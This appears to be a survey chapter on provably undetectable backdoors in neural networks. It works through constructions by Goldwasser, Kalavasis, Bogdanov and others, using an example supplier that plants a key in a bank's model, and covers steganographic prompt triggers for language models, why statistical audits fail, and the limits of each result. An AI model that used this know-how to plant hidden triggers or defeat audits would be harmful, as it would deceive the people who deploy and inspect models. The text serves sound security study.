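*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) extended the idea to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes the method as compiling cryptographic operations directly into the weights. Draguns and colleagues claim that nobody without the key can efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with full access to the model.

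This seriously limits companies that test language models by searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour. Neither a better search algorithm nor using the weights to guide the search will find the trigger, unless it breaks the underlying cryptography. But an inspector might still recognise an unelicitable backdoor by the cryptographic machinery in the weights, and might be able to disable it without ever seeing it work. Kaneko treats noticing a backdoor, eliciting a trigger, reconstructing the rule that recognises triggers, and removing the behaviour as separate problems, and a proof that one is hard does not show that the others are.

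Kaneko also shows that the attacker has to do more than add bad examples to the training data. If the labels on those examples are the only information the training procedure has about which inputs are triggers, then it can install the backdoor only by learning the rule from labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker to install. Draguns and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the weights directly.

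### Limits on black-box evaluation

The signature backdoor shows that testing can miss a deliberately hidden fault. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how wrong a tester's estimate of a model's risk can be, whether or not anyone has hidden a fault. One example is a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

Let ε be the share of test inputs that are triggers and δ the share among inputs in real use. Let L be the extra harm that a trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester runs the model on m random test inputs and then estimates its average harm in use. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

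(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose one test scene in 10,000 is snowy, but one in five is snowy where the owner lives. A faulty car always fails in snow (L = 1) and never otherwise, so its true risk is 0.2, while a sound car's is 0. After 1,000 test scenes, the chance of having seen no snow is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. In that case the two cars have produced identical results, and any estimate must be at least 0.1 away from one of the true values. The bound gives (0.2 / 4) × 0.905 ≈ 0.045, so for at least one of the cars the tester will be off by 4.5 percentage points or more on average. (A tighter version of the same argument roughly doubles this.)

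The obvious remedy is to test the car in snow. Srivastava has a second bound for testers who choose their inputs and adapt as they go, but it is much weaker:

(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is (0.0001 / 4) × 0.9, or about 0.00002. In the proof, the triggers are placed at random among all possible inputs, so that a tester who can choose inputs has no choice better than any other. But users then rarely encounter the triggers either. A tester who reported a risk of zero would be off by only about 0.0001 on average. The theorem is correct, but it gives little reason to worry about accidental faults of this kind.

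Triggers can be rare for every tester and common in use only if someone in the outside world knows a secret. Srivastava's third result uses a trapdoor function f, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Each input is a pair (x, p), and it is a trigger if f(p) = x. A random pair of n-bit strings is a trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Someone with the trapdoor can work out a matching p for any x, and so can make every input in use a trigger.

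This protection disappears if the tester can compute f, as Srivastava acknowledges. A tester who reads f out of the model's weights, for example, can pick any p and submit the pair (f(p), p), which is a trigger by definition. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness, because the check in its weights lets a reader recognise valid signatures but not make them. Srivastava's bounds concern models built to be as hard to test as possible, and don't show that ordinary training produces such models.

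## Backdoors that inspecting the weights cannot find

The signature backdoor needs a circuit that an inspector can find by reading the whole network. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that adds no parts to the network. Snoogle runs the training procedure in the bank's contract on the bank's data, and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. Under standard assumptions, this backdoor is white-box undetectable, even if the auditor also has all the training data.

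### A network with a random first layer

The construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap way to approximate a more expensive family of classifiers. The network has one hidden layer of m units. Unit i has a weight vector gᵢ, with one entry for each of the d input numbers, and an offset bᵢ between 0 and 1. Its output is

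φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the dot product of the two vectors, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The number in the inner brackets is the input's position at that unit, measured in full turns of the cosine.

The training procedure draws every entry of the hidden-layer weights gᵢ from a standard normal distribution and keeps them fixed. It fits only the output weights w, and the model outputs the sign of the score w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x). Any method of fitting a linear classifier works, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

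An auditor who opens a clean model of this kind finds a large table of random numbers, followed by a short list of trained ones. The hidden layer contains little to interpret, since each unit just measures the input along a random direction.

### Planting the key

A cosine repeats after every full turn, and half a turn reverses its sign. Snoogle picks a secret vector s, the key, and draws the hidden weights so that every product ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. It can do this by drawing ordinary random vectors and discarding those whose product with s is not close to a half-integer. Snoogle then trains the output layer in the usual way. To trigger the backdoor, it adds s to the input, which shifts the cosine at every hidden unit by a whole number of turns plus about half a turn.

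Suppose an application has position 0.10 at one unit, so the unit outputs cos(2π × 0.10) = 0.809. If the unit's product with the key is 3.5, adding the key moves the position to 3.60 and the output to −0.809. An honest unit has no special relation to the key, so its product might be 3.2, which would move the position to 3.30 and the output to −0.309.

The table follows this unit and two others through a toy network with output weights 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4.

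| Unit | Output on x | Planted product with key | Output on x + s | Honest product with key | Output on x + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.809 | 3.5 | −0.809 | 3.2 | −0.309 |
| 2 | −0.309 | −1.5 | 0.309 | −1.4 | 0.809 |
| 3 | −0.951 | 0.5 | 0.951 | 0.9 | −0.588 |
| Score | 0.692 | | −0.692 | | 0.323 |

In the planted network the score changes sign exactly, whatever the output weights are. In the honest network it moves to an unrelated value.

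In practice, the products are only close to half-integers. If each product is within t of its half-integer, each output is off by at most 2πt, and the score is off by at most 2πt√m when the output weights form a vector of length 1. The answer still flips if the original score was further from zero than that. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that valid inputs do not have scores extremely close to zero, so Snoogle can choose t small enough to flip the answer for every valid input.

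### The theorem and the problem behind it

The theorem holds for any data distribution and any whole number c. The key has at most d^(1/c) non-zero entries and a length of 2d^(1/(2c)). For a greyscale image with a million pixels and c = 3, Snoogle changes at most 100 pixels, and the key has length 20.

Goldwasser and colleagues get such a sparse key by planting the pattern in only 100 of the million entries of each weight vector and filling the rest with ordinary random noise. Making the trigger subtler in this way also makes the backdoor easier to detect, because the auditor's task is only as hard as finding the pattern in 100 dimensions.

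The proof is a reduction like the one for Alice's ciphertexts. To test whether a set of vectors is honest or planted, one can use them as hidden weights, add random offsets, train an output layer and run an auditor's distinguisher on the resulting model. That model is exactly a clean one if the vectors are honest and exactly Snoogle's if they are planted, so any advantage the distinguisher has on models is also an advantage on vectors.

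Telling the vectors apart is a version of Learning With Errors (LWE), a problem from cryptography. In LWE, someone chooses a secret list of whole numbers and publishes many slightly wrong equations about them, using arithmetic that wraps around at some number q. With q = 17 and secret numbers s₁ and s₂, one equation might be 3s₁ + 11s₂ ≈ 5. Gaussian elimination would solve the equations if they were exact, but nobody knows an efficient method that works despite the errors.

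Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced a version with real numbers, Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). Each sample is a normally distributed vector y together with a number

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1)

where u is a secret direction, γ is a fixed scale and e is a small random error. The task is to tell such samples from ones in which z is random. Anyone who keeps only the samples with z close to 0 is left with vectors in thin parallel layers, which Bruna and colleagues call "Gaussian pancakes". Goldwasser and colleagues keep those with z close to 1/2 instead. The vectors that remain are Snoogle's weights, and the key is γu.

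Bruna and colleagues proved that, in n dimensions with γ at least 2√n, an efficient solution to CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. A lattice is the grid of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors, and a typical problem is to estimate the length of its shortest non-zero vector. The quantum algorithm would work on every lattice, including the hardest. The backdoor is therefore undetectable if at least one of two standard lattice problems is hard for quantum computers.

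Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures*, found a simpler reduction to CLWE, directly from LWE and with no quantum step. They also showed that CLWE stays hard when γ is much smaller than √n, which in principle allows a shorter key. LWE is central to the new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers, so a general method for detecting these backdoors would threaten that encryption too. This doesn't settle how far to trust the assumption that LWE is hard.

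The errors are as important here as in LWE, so Snoogle must make the products close to half-integers but not exact. If every product were exactly a half-integer, an auditor could find the key with LLL, an algorithm for finding short lattice vectors. LLL would add together whole-number multiples of n + 1 weight vectors to produce one extremely short vector. The product of that vector with the key would be both tiny and a multiple of one half, so it would have to be zero. Enough such equations determine the key's direction. When the products are slightly off, the multiples are so large that they amplify the errors until the equations are useless.

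### Why statistical tests fail

Someone who has the key can confirm the backdoor with one line of code, by checking that the key's inner product with every weight vector is close to a half-integer. An auditor without the key has to find the right direction first. Bruna and colleagues calculate that the statistical distance between a single planted vector and an honest one is more than 1/2, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the weights do contain information about the backdoor. An auditor with unlimited time could find the key by trying every direction, but the search is hard because the layers are invisible from almost all directions.

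Spectral methods, which researchers have used against other backdoors, measure how much a set of vectors varies in each direction and look for a direction that stands out. Along the key's direction, the planted vectors sit in evenly spaced layers instead of following a smooth bell curve, but the layers are so close together that their variance almost exactly matches the bell curve's. With 100 key entries and γ = 20, the formula of Bruna and colleagues gives a difference in variance of about 10⁻⁵⁴³. Even if an auditor happens to check the right direction, estimating the variance from a billion vectors gives a random error of around 10⁻⁵, which is far too large to detect that difference.

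Variance is a polynomial of degree 2 in the weights, and an auditor could try higher degrees. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) shows that polynomials of degree proportional to γ² are enough to solve CLWE in the range it studies. If LWE is as hard as cryptographers believe, no method can do very much better there. If the unknown constant of proportionality is 1, the degree for γ = 20 is 400. A general polynomial of degree 400 in 100 variables has about 10¹⁰⁷ terms.

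Bruna and colleagues also proved that when γ is at least of order √n, any method that works by averaging functions over the vectors needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with n. This holds for any functions, even if each average is exponentially precise. The proof needs no unproved assumption, but it doesn't cover LLL, which looks for exact relations between individual vectors. The backdoor's only protection against algorithms of that kind is the presumed hardness of lattice problems.

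Describing one unit at a time fails here, as it did with Read's formula. "This unit measures the input along a direction that looks random" is accurate for every unit in Snoogle's network, but it leaves out that all the directions are related in the same way to one secret vector.

### A working implementation

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the backdoor with the ordinary Python libraries numpy and scipy (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026). Their main network had 64 inputs, 1,200 hidden units and a key with 10 non-zero entries, and they trained it on 6,000 examples. It was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean network on the same data.

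At first the key flipped only 86.9% of the answers, although under the theorem it should flip all of them. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to the tolerance, which their program had set to t = 0.1, the loosest value that met its other conditions. Errors of that size across 1,200 units could outweigh the original score. With t = 0.001, the key flipped 99.8% of answers.

A tighter tolerance makes the weights slower to draw, because the simple method has to discard almost every vector. Collins and colleagues therefore derived a second method that discards none, by picking a layer first and then a point within it. It reached 99.9%, and did at least as well when they varied the number of inputs and the share of them that the key covered, from 8% to 50%.

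They also ran six statistical tests. Two checked whether the weights followed a normal distribution, and one looked for directions with unusual variance. The other three compared the backdoored and clean models on their scores, share of positive answers and spread of confidence. None found a significant difference at either tolerance.

I would not rely much on the tests. Collins and colleagues also found nothing when they ran the same comparison on pairs of clean models, so the tests seem to raise few false alarms. But they did not check whether the tests would catch a badly hidden backdoor. None of the six tests was a lattice method such as LLL, and they caution that a problem that becomes hard at larger sizes may be easy with a key this small. The study does show that the mechanism works and that planting it takes no cryptographic software.

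### What the key is worth

Collins and colleagues also tried random keys, which flipped about 49% of answers. They took this as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the right key. But it also means that someone without a key can add a random vector to an application and have about an even chance of changing the answer. If attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 99.9% of applications.

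In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the more general objection that an attacker without the key can outperform the key-holder on this backdoor.

A short calculation shows one way this could happen, though they may have another in mind. Suppose an outsider adds a random vector of length r to the input. Its product with each weight vector is normally distributed with standard deviation r, and on average a unit's new output is only e^(−2π²r²) times its old one. For r = 1, that factor is about three billionths. The new score is then almost unrelated to the old one, and its sign is close to a coin toss. In the million-pixel example the key has length 20, so an outsider who can test a few random changes needs one only a twentieth as long as the key.

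By the same formula, the network treats two inputs as similar only when they are within a few tenths of each other. Adding the key moves an application far from any similar application, so calling the trigger "a small change to the input" understates it, even if it alters only 100 numbers out of a million.

Snoogle's customers still benefit from buying the key, because it works the first time on every application and they do not need a copy of the bank's model to test it on. The objection also does not affect the proof of undetectability. But this backdoor adds little to what a determined outsider with a copy of the model could already do, so the construction matters more as proof that a secret can be hidden in a model's weights than as an attack.

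The key is also easy to expose, because anyone who has both an application and its triggered version can recover it. If the bank obtains such a pair, it can check the key against the hidden units. In an honest network, a product falls within 0.001 of a half-integer about one time in 500, so finding all 1,200 that close would confirm the backdoor. Collins and colleagues add that repeated use might leave a pattern in the bank's records, since every triggered application contains the same added vector. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one backdoor could be both non-replicable, like the signature backdoor, and white-box undetectable in a natural training procedure.

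### A version with ReLU units

Goldwasser and colleagues' other white-box construction uses ReLU units, which are much more common in practice. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. The hidden weights are again random and untrained. The network averages the outputs of its hidden units and approves the application if the average is above a threshold, and this threshold is the only value set by training.

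This time Snoogle gives the weight vectors a higher variance, 1 + θ, along a secret direction ν, whereas honest weight vectors have variance 1 in every direction. The direction ν is a unit vector with few non-zero entries. Snoogle triggers the backdoor by adding λν to the input, for some number λ.

Suppose θ = 0.5 and λ = 4, and an application has length 1 and is at right angles to ν. Before the change, the sum entering each unit has variance 1, and the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Adding 4ν raises the variance to 1 + 16 × 1.5 = 25 and the average output to 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. A useful threshold has to be near 0.40, so the new average is well above it and the bank approves the loan. The trigger can only raise the average, so it can only move a decision towards approval, which is what Snoogle's customers want.

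The weak-backdoor objection applies here too. The same change would produce an average of about 1.64 in an honest network, because an average over random directions depends mostly on the input's length. An outsider could reach 1.99 by adding any vector of length 4.9 at right angles to the application. With its secret, Snoogle needs a vector of length 4.

To detect this backdoor, an auditor has to solve Sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a set of vectors has extra variance along some unknown direction with few non-zero entries. If there are about as many vectors as dimensions, chance alone makes some directions look almost four times as variable as they really are, so a true variance of 1.5 does not stand out.

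The auditor could also measure the variance at each input separately. With 10,000 inputs, 10,000 units and 100 non-zero entries in ν, all of equal size, each affected input has a variance of 1.005, and the excess of 0.005 is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.014. A key with only five non-zero entries would be easier to find, because each affected input would have a variance of 1.1, about seven sampling errors above normal. The backdoor therefore stays hidden only if θ shrinks as the key gets sparser. Goldwasser and colleagues do not state this condition explicitly in their brief statement of the result.

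The evidence that Sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique problem. Someone builds a network by tossing a coin for each pair of n points to decide whether to join them, then secretly picks k of the points and joins every pair among them. The task is to tell this network from one with no planted group. With a million points, the largest fully joined group that arises by chance has a few dozen members, but no known efficient method reliably detects a planted group much smaller than √n, which is 1,000 here.

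The resulting guarantee is weaker than the one for Fourier features. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that the distinguishing advantage tends to zero as the network grows but is not negligible. The construction therefore does not meet the strict definition of undetectability, and an auditor with enough models from the same supplier might notice a difference. Eggen and colleagues also describe the construction's practical usefulness as unverified, since a network that learns a single threshold cannot learn much.

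### Why the first layer has to be random

Both constructions depend on a hidden layer that keeps its initial random weights. Developers of modern networks also start with random weights, but they then adjust every layer during training, which could push Snoogle's products away from their half-integers. Goldwasser and colleagues present the construction as a proof of concept and do not establish whether these backdoors survive further training.

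The random layer also makes the proof possible. Undetectability is defined by comparison with clean models, and for random Fourier features the training procedure specifies the exact distribution of clean hidden weights. This gives Snoogle a precise target to imitate, and cryptographers already had a hard problem about telling such an imitation from the real distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of the weights in a fully trained deep network, so an attacker who wants a similar proof must find another way to specify what a clean model looks like.

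## From one-layer networks to deep networks and language models

To specify what a clean deep network looks like, researchers have added something random and mathematically simple to the honest procedure as well as the backdoored one, such as an obfuscation step, a frozen first layer, or noise on the finished weights. The practical importance of these theorems depends on whether honest suppliers would make such additions.

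### Obfuscated networks

Kalavasis and colleagues allow any training method, but their honest supplier scrambles the trained network with indistinguishability obfuscation before delivering it. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is hard to understand. "Hard to understand" is defined using two programs of the same size that give the same output on every input, such as one that computes (a + b)² and one that computes a² + 2ab + b², padded to equal length. The obfuscator is secure if no efficient procedure can determine from the scrambled version which of the two programs it came from, except with a negligible advantage over guessing.

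The honest supplier trains a network, converts it into a circuit of simple logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. Snoogle does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it.

The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient procedure can distinguish from a random one. Snoogle picks a secret seed s of, say, 128 bits and stores the 256-bit string t = G(s) in the circuit. The circuit applies G to some of the input's least significant bits and compares the result with t. If they match, the circuit gives the answer Snoogle wants. The circuit contains t but not s, and nobody can efficiently work out s from t.

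Reading the obfuscated network doesn't help an auditor. We can see why by imagining a third network that has the same check but stores a truly random t.

1. No efficient auditor can tell Snoogle's network from the imaginary one, because that would mean telling the output of G from true randomness.
2. G has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, and there are 2²⁵⁶ strings of 256 bits. A random t is therefore almost certain not to be an output of G, so no input can ever pass the check. The imaginary network then gives the same answers as the clean one.
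3. Since the two circuits compute the same function, the obfuscator makes them indistinguishable.

Snoogle's network therefore looks like the imaginary one, which looks like the clean one. Kalavasis and colleagues also require a valid digital signature before the backdoor activates, so it is non-replicable as well as white-box undetectable. Snoogle can make the change to each input number as small as it likes, if the network stores its inputs precisely enough.

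Text has no least significant bits, so the backdoor for language models uses steganography, which hides a message inside an innocent-looking one. The delivered program contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and a prompt with the seed hidden in it switches from the first to the second. The construction assumes that a suitable way of hiding bits in prompts exists. It also leaves out the signature, so anyone who extracts the seed from one such prompt can reuse it.

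This is the most general of the white-box results, but its clean models are unusual because they are obfuscated too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that a supplier might obfuscate a model to protect trade secrets or private training data, but the honest model is then as unreadable as the backdoored one. A bank that wanted a researcher to study its model would have to insist on an unobfuscated copy, which the theorem does not cover. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* also describes indistinguishability obfuscation as still "far from practical".

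Kalavasis and colleagues themselves think it unlikely that anyone can plant white-box undetectable backdoors under every training procedure. If training is deterministic, for example, each dataset produces exactly one clean model, so an auditor with the data can recompute that model and compare it with the one supplied.

### A deep network with a frozen first layer

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa need no obfuscation. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three constraints:

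- The first layer is a table of m × n random, normally distributed weights that training never changes. It compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number m.
- The later layers can learn anything, as long as they do not stretch some differences between inputs far more than others. The ratio of the greatest stretch to the least is called the distortion.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the pixel values 0 to 255.

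Engineers do sometimes use random compression of this kind, because it roughly preserves the distances between data points and leaves fewer weights to train.

The key is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and the trigger adds z to the input. Snoogle chooses z first and then draws the first-layer weights so that the effects of adding z almost cancel at every unit. Suppose a unit has the weights 0.9, −1.4, 0.3 and 0.7. Adding 1 to every input moves its output by 0.5, but adding the pattern +1, +1, −1, +1 moves it by only 0.9 − 1.4 − 0.3 + 0.7 = −0.1. Anyone can try all 16 patterns for four inputs, but a network with 10,000 inputs and 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, and the effects have to almost cancel at all 100 units at once.

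Since the first layer hardly responds to the trigger, the later layers hardly do either, so the key-holder can change an input while keeping the output almost the same. Unlike the control Snoogle sold to the bank's customers, this cannot turn a refusal into an approval, but it would let someone change every figure in an approved application with almost no effect on the score. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa leave open whether a similar method could give stronger control.

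The backdoor's strength is the ratio described earlier, of an outsider's best gap between outputs to the key-holder's worst. Their main result, Theorem 7, says that Snoogle can modify any efficient training procedure for these networks so that it also produces a key. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

statistical distance from clean models ≈ √(m/n)

backdoor strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion)

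For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance is √0.01 = 0.1. The strength is 2¹⁰⁰ / 1,000 (about 10²⁷) divided by the distortion.

The distortion can use up much of that. A common type of unit, the leaky ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01, so each layer can contribute a factor of 100 to the distortion. Ten layers could contribute 10²⁰, leaving a guaranteed strength of about 10⁷. With fourteen layers, the guaranteed strength would fall below 1, so the theorem would no longer guarantee the key-holder any advantage, though there may still be one.

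### Why unlimited computing power barely helps

The bound on the distance holds for every auditor, efficient or not. An auditor with unlimited time could try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns and find z, but that wouldn't show that anyone planted it. Each pattern has only a tiny chance of cancelling at every unit, but there are so many patterns that a typical honest network of this kind also has a great many that do. Snoogle's backdoor is its knowledge of one such pattern, and the weights don't contain that knowledge.

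Snoogle's procedure slightly favours some weight tables. The probability that it produces a given table is exactly proportional to the number of patterns that cancel in that table. Most of the proof shows that this number varies little from table to table.

Only the backdoor's strength depends on cryptographic assumptions. Without the key, finding any two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close as those the key-holder can find would require solving lattice problems that experts believe are hard. The theorem limits distortion because if a later layer could merge very different inputs, an outsider might find a collision there and bypass the first layer. Ordinary classifiers exceed this limit because they compress their data to a handful of scores at the end. The planted first layer would be just as hard to detect in such a classifier, but there would be no proof that outsiders can't do as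 well as the key-holder.

A distance of 0.1 is not negligible, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa give a simple test that exploits it. The auditor adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights. In the example, the expected total is 1,000,000 for an honest network and about 999,900 for Snoogle's, because each of Snoogle's 100 units has lost one direction in which its weights could vary. The total varies randomly by about 1,400, so the test has an advantage of only about 0.03 on a single network. Over 10,000 networks from the same supplier, though, the shortfall adds up to a million, about seven times the random variation. Snoogle can reduce the distance by compressing more, but the distance shrinks slowly. Reaching 2⁻⁴⁰ would require n to be 2⁸⁰ times m.

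### Experiments outside the theorem's range

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a simple classifier using those numbers was about 89% accurate. The lists for a picture and its altered version were much closer together than the lists for two ordinary pictures of the same kind of garment.

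This shows that the mechanism works, but the theorem guarantees little for a network this small. Its first layer compresses 784 numbers to 256, which gives a distance of about 0.57 and a guaranteed strength of about 0.02 even before dividing by the distortion.

In a separate test on single layers with 100 inputs, the planted key left gaps of 1.6 to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, hundreds of millions of times smaller than the 0.03 to 0.13 left by the best of three search algorithms. But to get gaps that small, the researchers planted the key far more tightly than the theorem allows, so its proof of undetectability does not cover these layers. They acknowledge that the layers are no longer statistically close to honest ones. They think efficient auditors may still be unable to tell the difference, but have not proved it.

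### Pre-trained image classifiers

A supplier who downloads a finished classifier has no random first layer to tamper with. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from such a classifier and change only its final, fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. They add random noise to some of the weights, and a weaker pattern in a secret direction that involves few of the inputs to each layer. The pattern carries the trigger's signal to the class the attacker wants.

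The clean reference is the same classifier with the noise but without the pattern. To tell it apart from the backdoored classifier, an auditor has to solve Sparse PCA, the same problem that makes the one-layer ReLU backdoor hard to detect. As in that case, an efficient auditor's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider but need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

The experiments tested three kinds of network on photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), house-number digits (SVHN) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). The table gives averages over ten runs. "Attack success" is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The last column gives the average distinguishing advantage of three published detectors.

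| Images and network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success | Same trigger on original | Detector advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 1.8% | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 18.6% | 0.03 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 28.6% | 0.10 |
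| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 0.9% | 0.20 |
| SVHN, Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.13 |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 11.6% | 0.07 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 2.8% | 0.10 |
| GTSRB, Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 1.2% | 0.23 |

The backdoor clearly works, although on traffic signs its success varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points.

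The mean detector advantage was 0.12, which is no better than guessing. Choudhary and colleagues tested ten pairs of models per configuration and ignored the sign of the difference in flag rates, so a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16. In total, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 clean references, and FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28. UNICORN flagged 28 and 15, a bigger difference than chance would usually produce.

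An accuracy test would have done much better on some of these networks. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the clean references averaged 86.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the backdoored models averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off at 85% would catch more than nine in ten backdoored models and flag almost no clean ones. A buyer who didn't know what accuracy to expect might miss the drop, but undetectability is supposed to hold against auditors who do know. The theorem applies to very wide layers, and these networks seem too narrow for it. The Vision Transformers lost at most 1.4 points, so the accuracy test would be much less useful on them.

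### Is a noisy copy a fair reference?

Choudhary and colleagues defend using a noisy copy of a clean model as their clean reference. They argue that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it classifies inputs, so if adding noise leaves every classification unchanged, the copy is also clean and a sound detector must pass it. A detector that can't distinguish the backdoored model from this copy must then either pass both or raise a false alarm.

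The first step holds only approximately. Their proof covers inputs that the original model classifies by a comfortable margin, which they assume is nearly all of them. In the experiments, the noisy copy agreed with the original on 97.17% to 99.97% of inputs. This agreement on typical inputs doesn't show that the two models agree on the rare inputs that would trigger a backdoor.

Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce the noisy copy. This is a serious problem for applying the theorem to the bank. If the bank's contract specifies ordinary training and an auditor can show that someone has added noise to the weights, the bank can reject the model without knowing whether the noise hides a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues would count some of those rejections as false alarms, but the bank would lose nothing, because honest suppliers don't add the noise. The theorem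 shows that an auditor who finds the noise can't efficiently determine whether it hides a backdoor, but it doesn't show that the noise is hard to find. An auditor who has the original classifier can find it by comparing the two sets of weights.

Eggen and colleagues also point out that the proof assumes ReLU units, while many modern networks use smoother alternatives. The difference mainly affects the proof that the trigger's signal gets through the layers.

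### Using directions the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues add no noise and compare their backdoored models with ordinarily trained ones. They observe that any network that can tell two classes apart must have an internal direction that separates them. Their backdoor strengthens one of these directions, and the trigger is an image pattern that pushes inputs along it, from a chosen source class to a chosen target class.

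They tested ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and on medical images of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue, with 16 pairs of classes in all. The trigger worked on 85% to 100% of images. Accuracy fell by up to nine percentage points for ResNet18 and up to three for the Vision Transformer. Neural Cleanse did not identify the backdoor for any of the 16 pairs.

The same triggers often worked on the clean models too. Averaged over the 16 pairs, they succeeded 53% of the time on clean models and 93% on backdoored ones. The backdoor's effect varied widely between pairs. The Vision Transformer's success rate rose from 0% to 89% for one pair of blood-cell types, but only from 96% to 100% for one pair of tissue classes.

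The key is also less secret than in the cryptographic constructions. It is a simplified version of the boundary between two classes, and Eggen and colleagues accept that a strong auditor could estimate it. An outsider with the model and some images might do the same and then compute a trigger. Eggen and colleagues did not measure how well an outsider could do this, so the backdoor's strength in the sense of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa is unknown.

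They conjecture that detection is impractical even for an auditor who knows the key. Trained weights already vary more in some directions than in others because of what the network has learned, so planted extra variation could look just like learned variation. An interpretability researcher who found the direction would probably describe it, correctly, as the feature that separates the two classes. The researcher would then have to decide whether it was stronger than it should be without a clean model for comparison, because the conjecture assumes that the auditor can't train one.

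This seems plausible, but it is much weaker evidence than a reduction to a well-studied problem. The Sparse PCA proof does not carry over, because it needs a random key and weights with a known distribution. Eggen and colleagues also have no rule for how much an attacker can strengthen a direction before it becomes noticeable.

### What counts as clean in each result

The table compares the white-box results, including the one-layer constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues.

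| Result | Networks covered | Clean reference | Undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One random hidden layer | The same network with honest randomness | Proved against efficient auditors, with negligible advantage, if lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One random hidden layer and a trained threshold | The same network with honest randomness | Proved against efficient auditors, with advantage tending to zero, if Sparse PCA is hard |
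| Kalavasis and colleagues | Deep networks and language models, after obfuscation | An obfuscated network | Proved against efficient auditors, with negligible advantage, if secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa | Deep networks with a frozen, compressing first layer | The same network with honest randomness | Proved against all auditors, with advantage at most about √(m/n) |
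| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | A copy with added noise | Proved against efficient auditors, with advantage tending to zero, if Sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet18 and Vision Transformer image classifiers | An ordinarily trained network | Conjectured |

None of these theorems covers an ordinarily trained language model whose weights the auditor can read. Kalavasis and colleagues cover language models only after obfuscation. The theorem of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa applies only if training leaves the first layer unchanged, whereas developers normally train every layer of a language model. Draguns and colleagues hid the triggers of the unelicitable backdoors they built into transformers, but did not prove that the backdoors themselves are undetectable.

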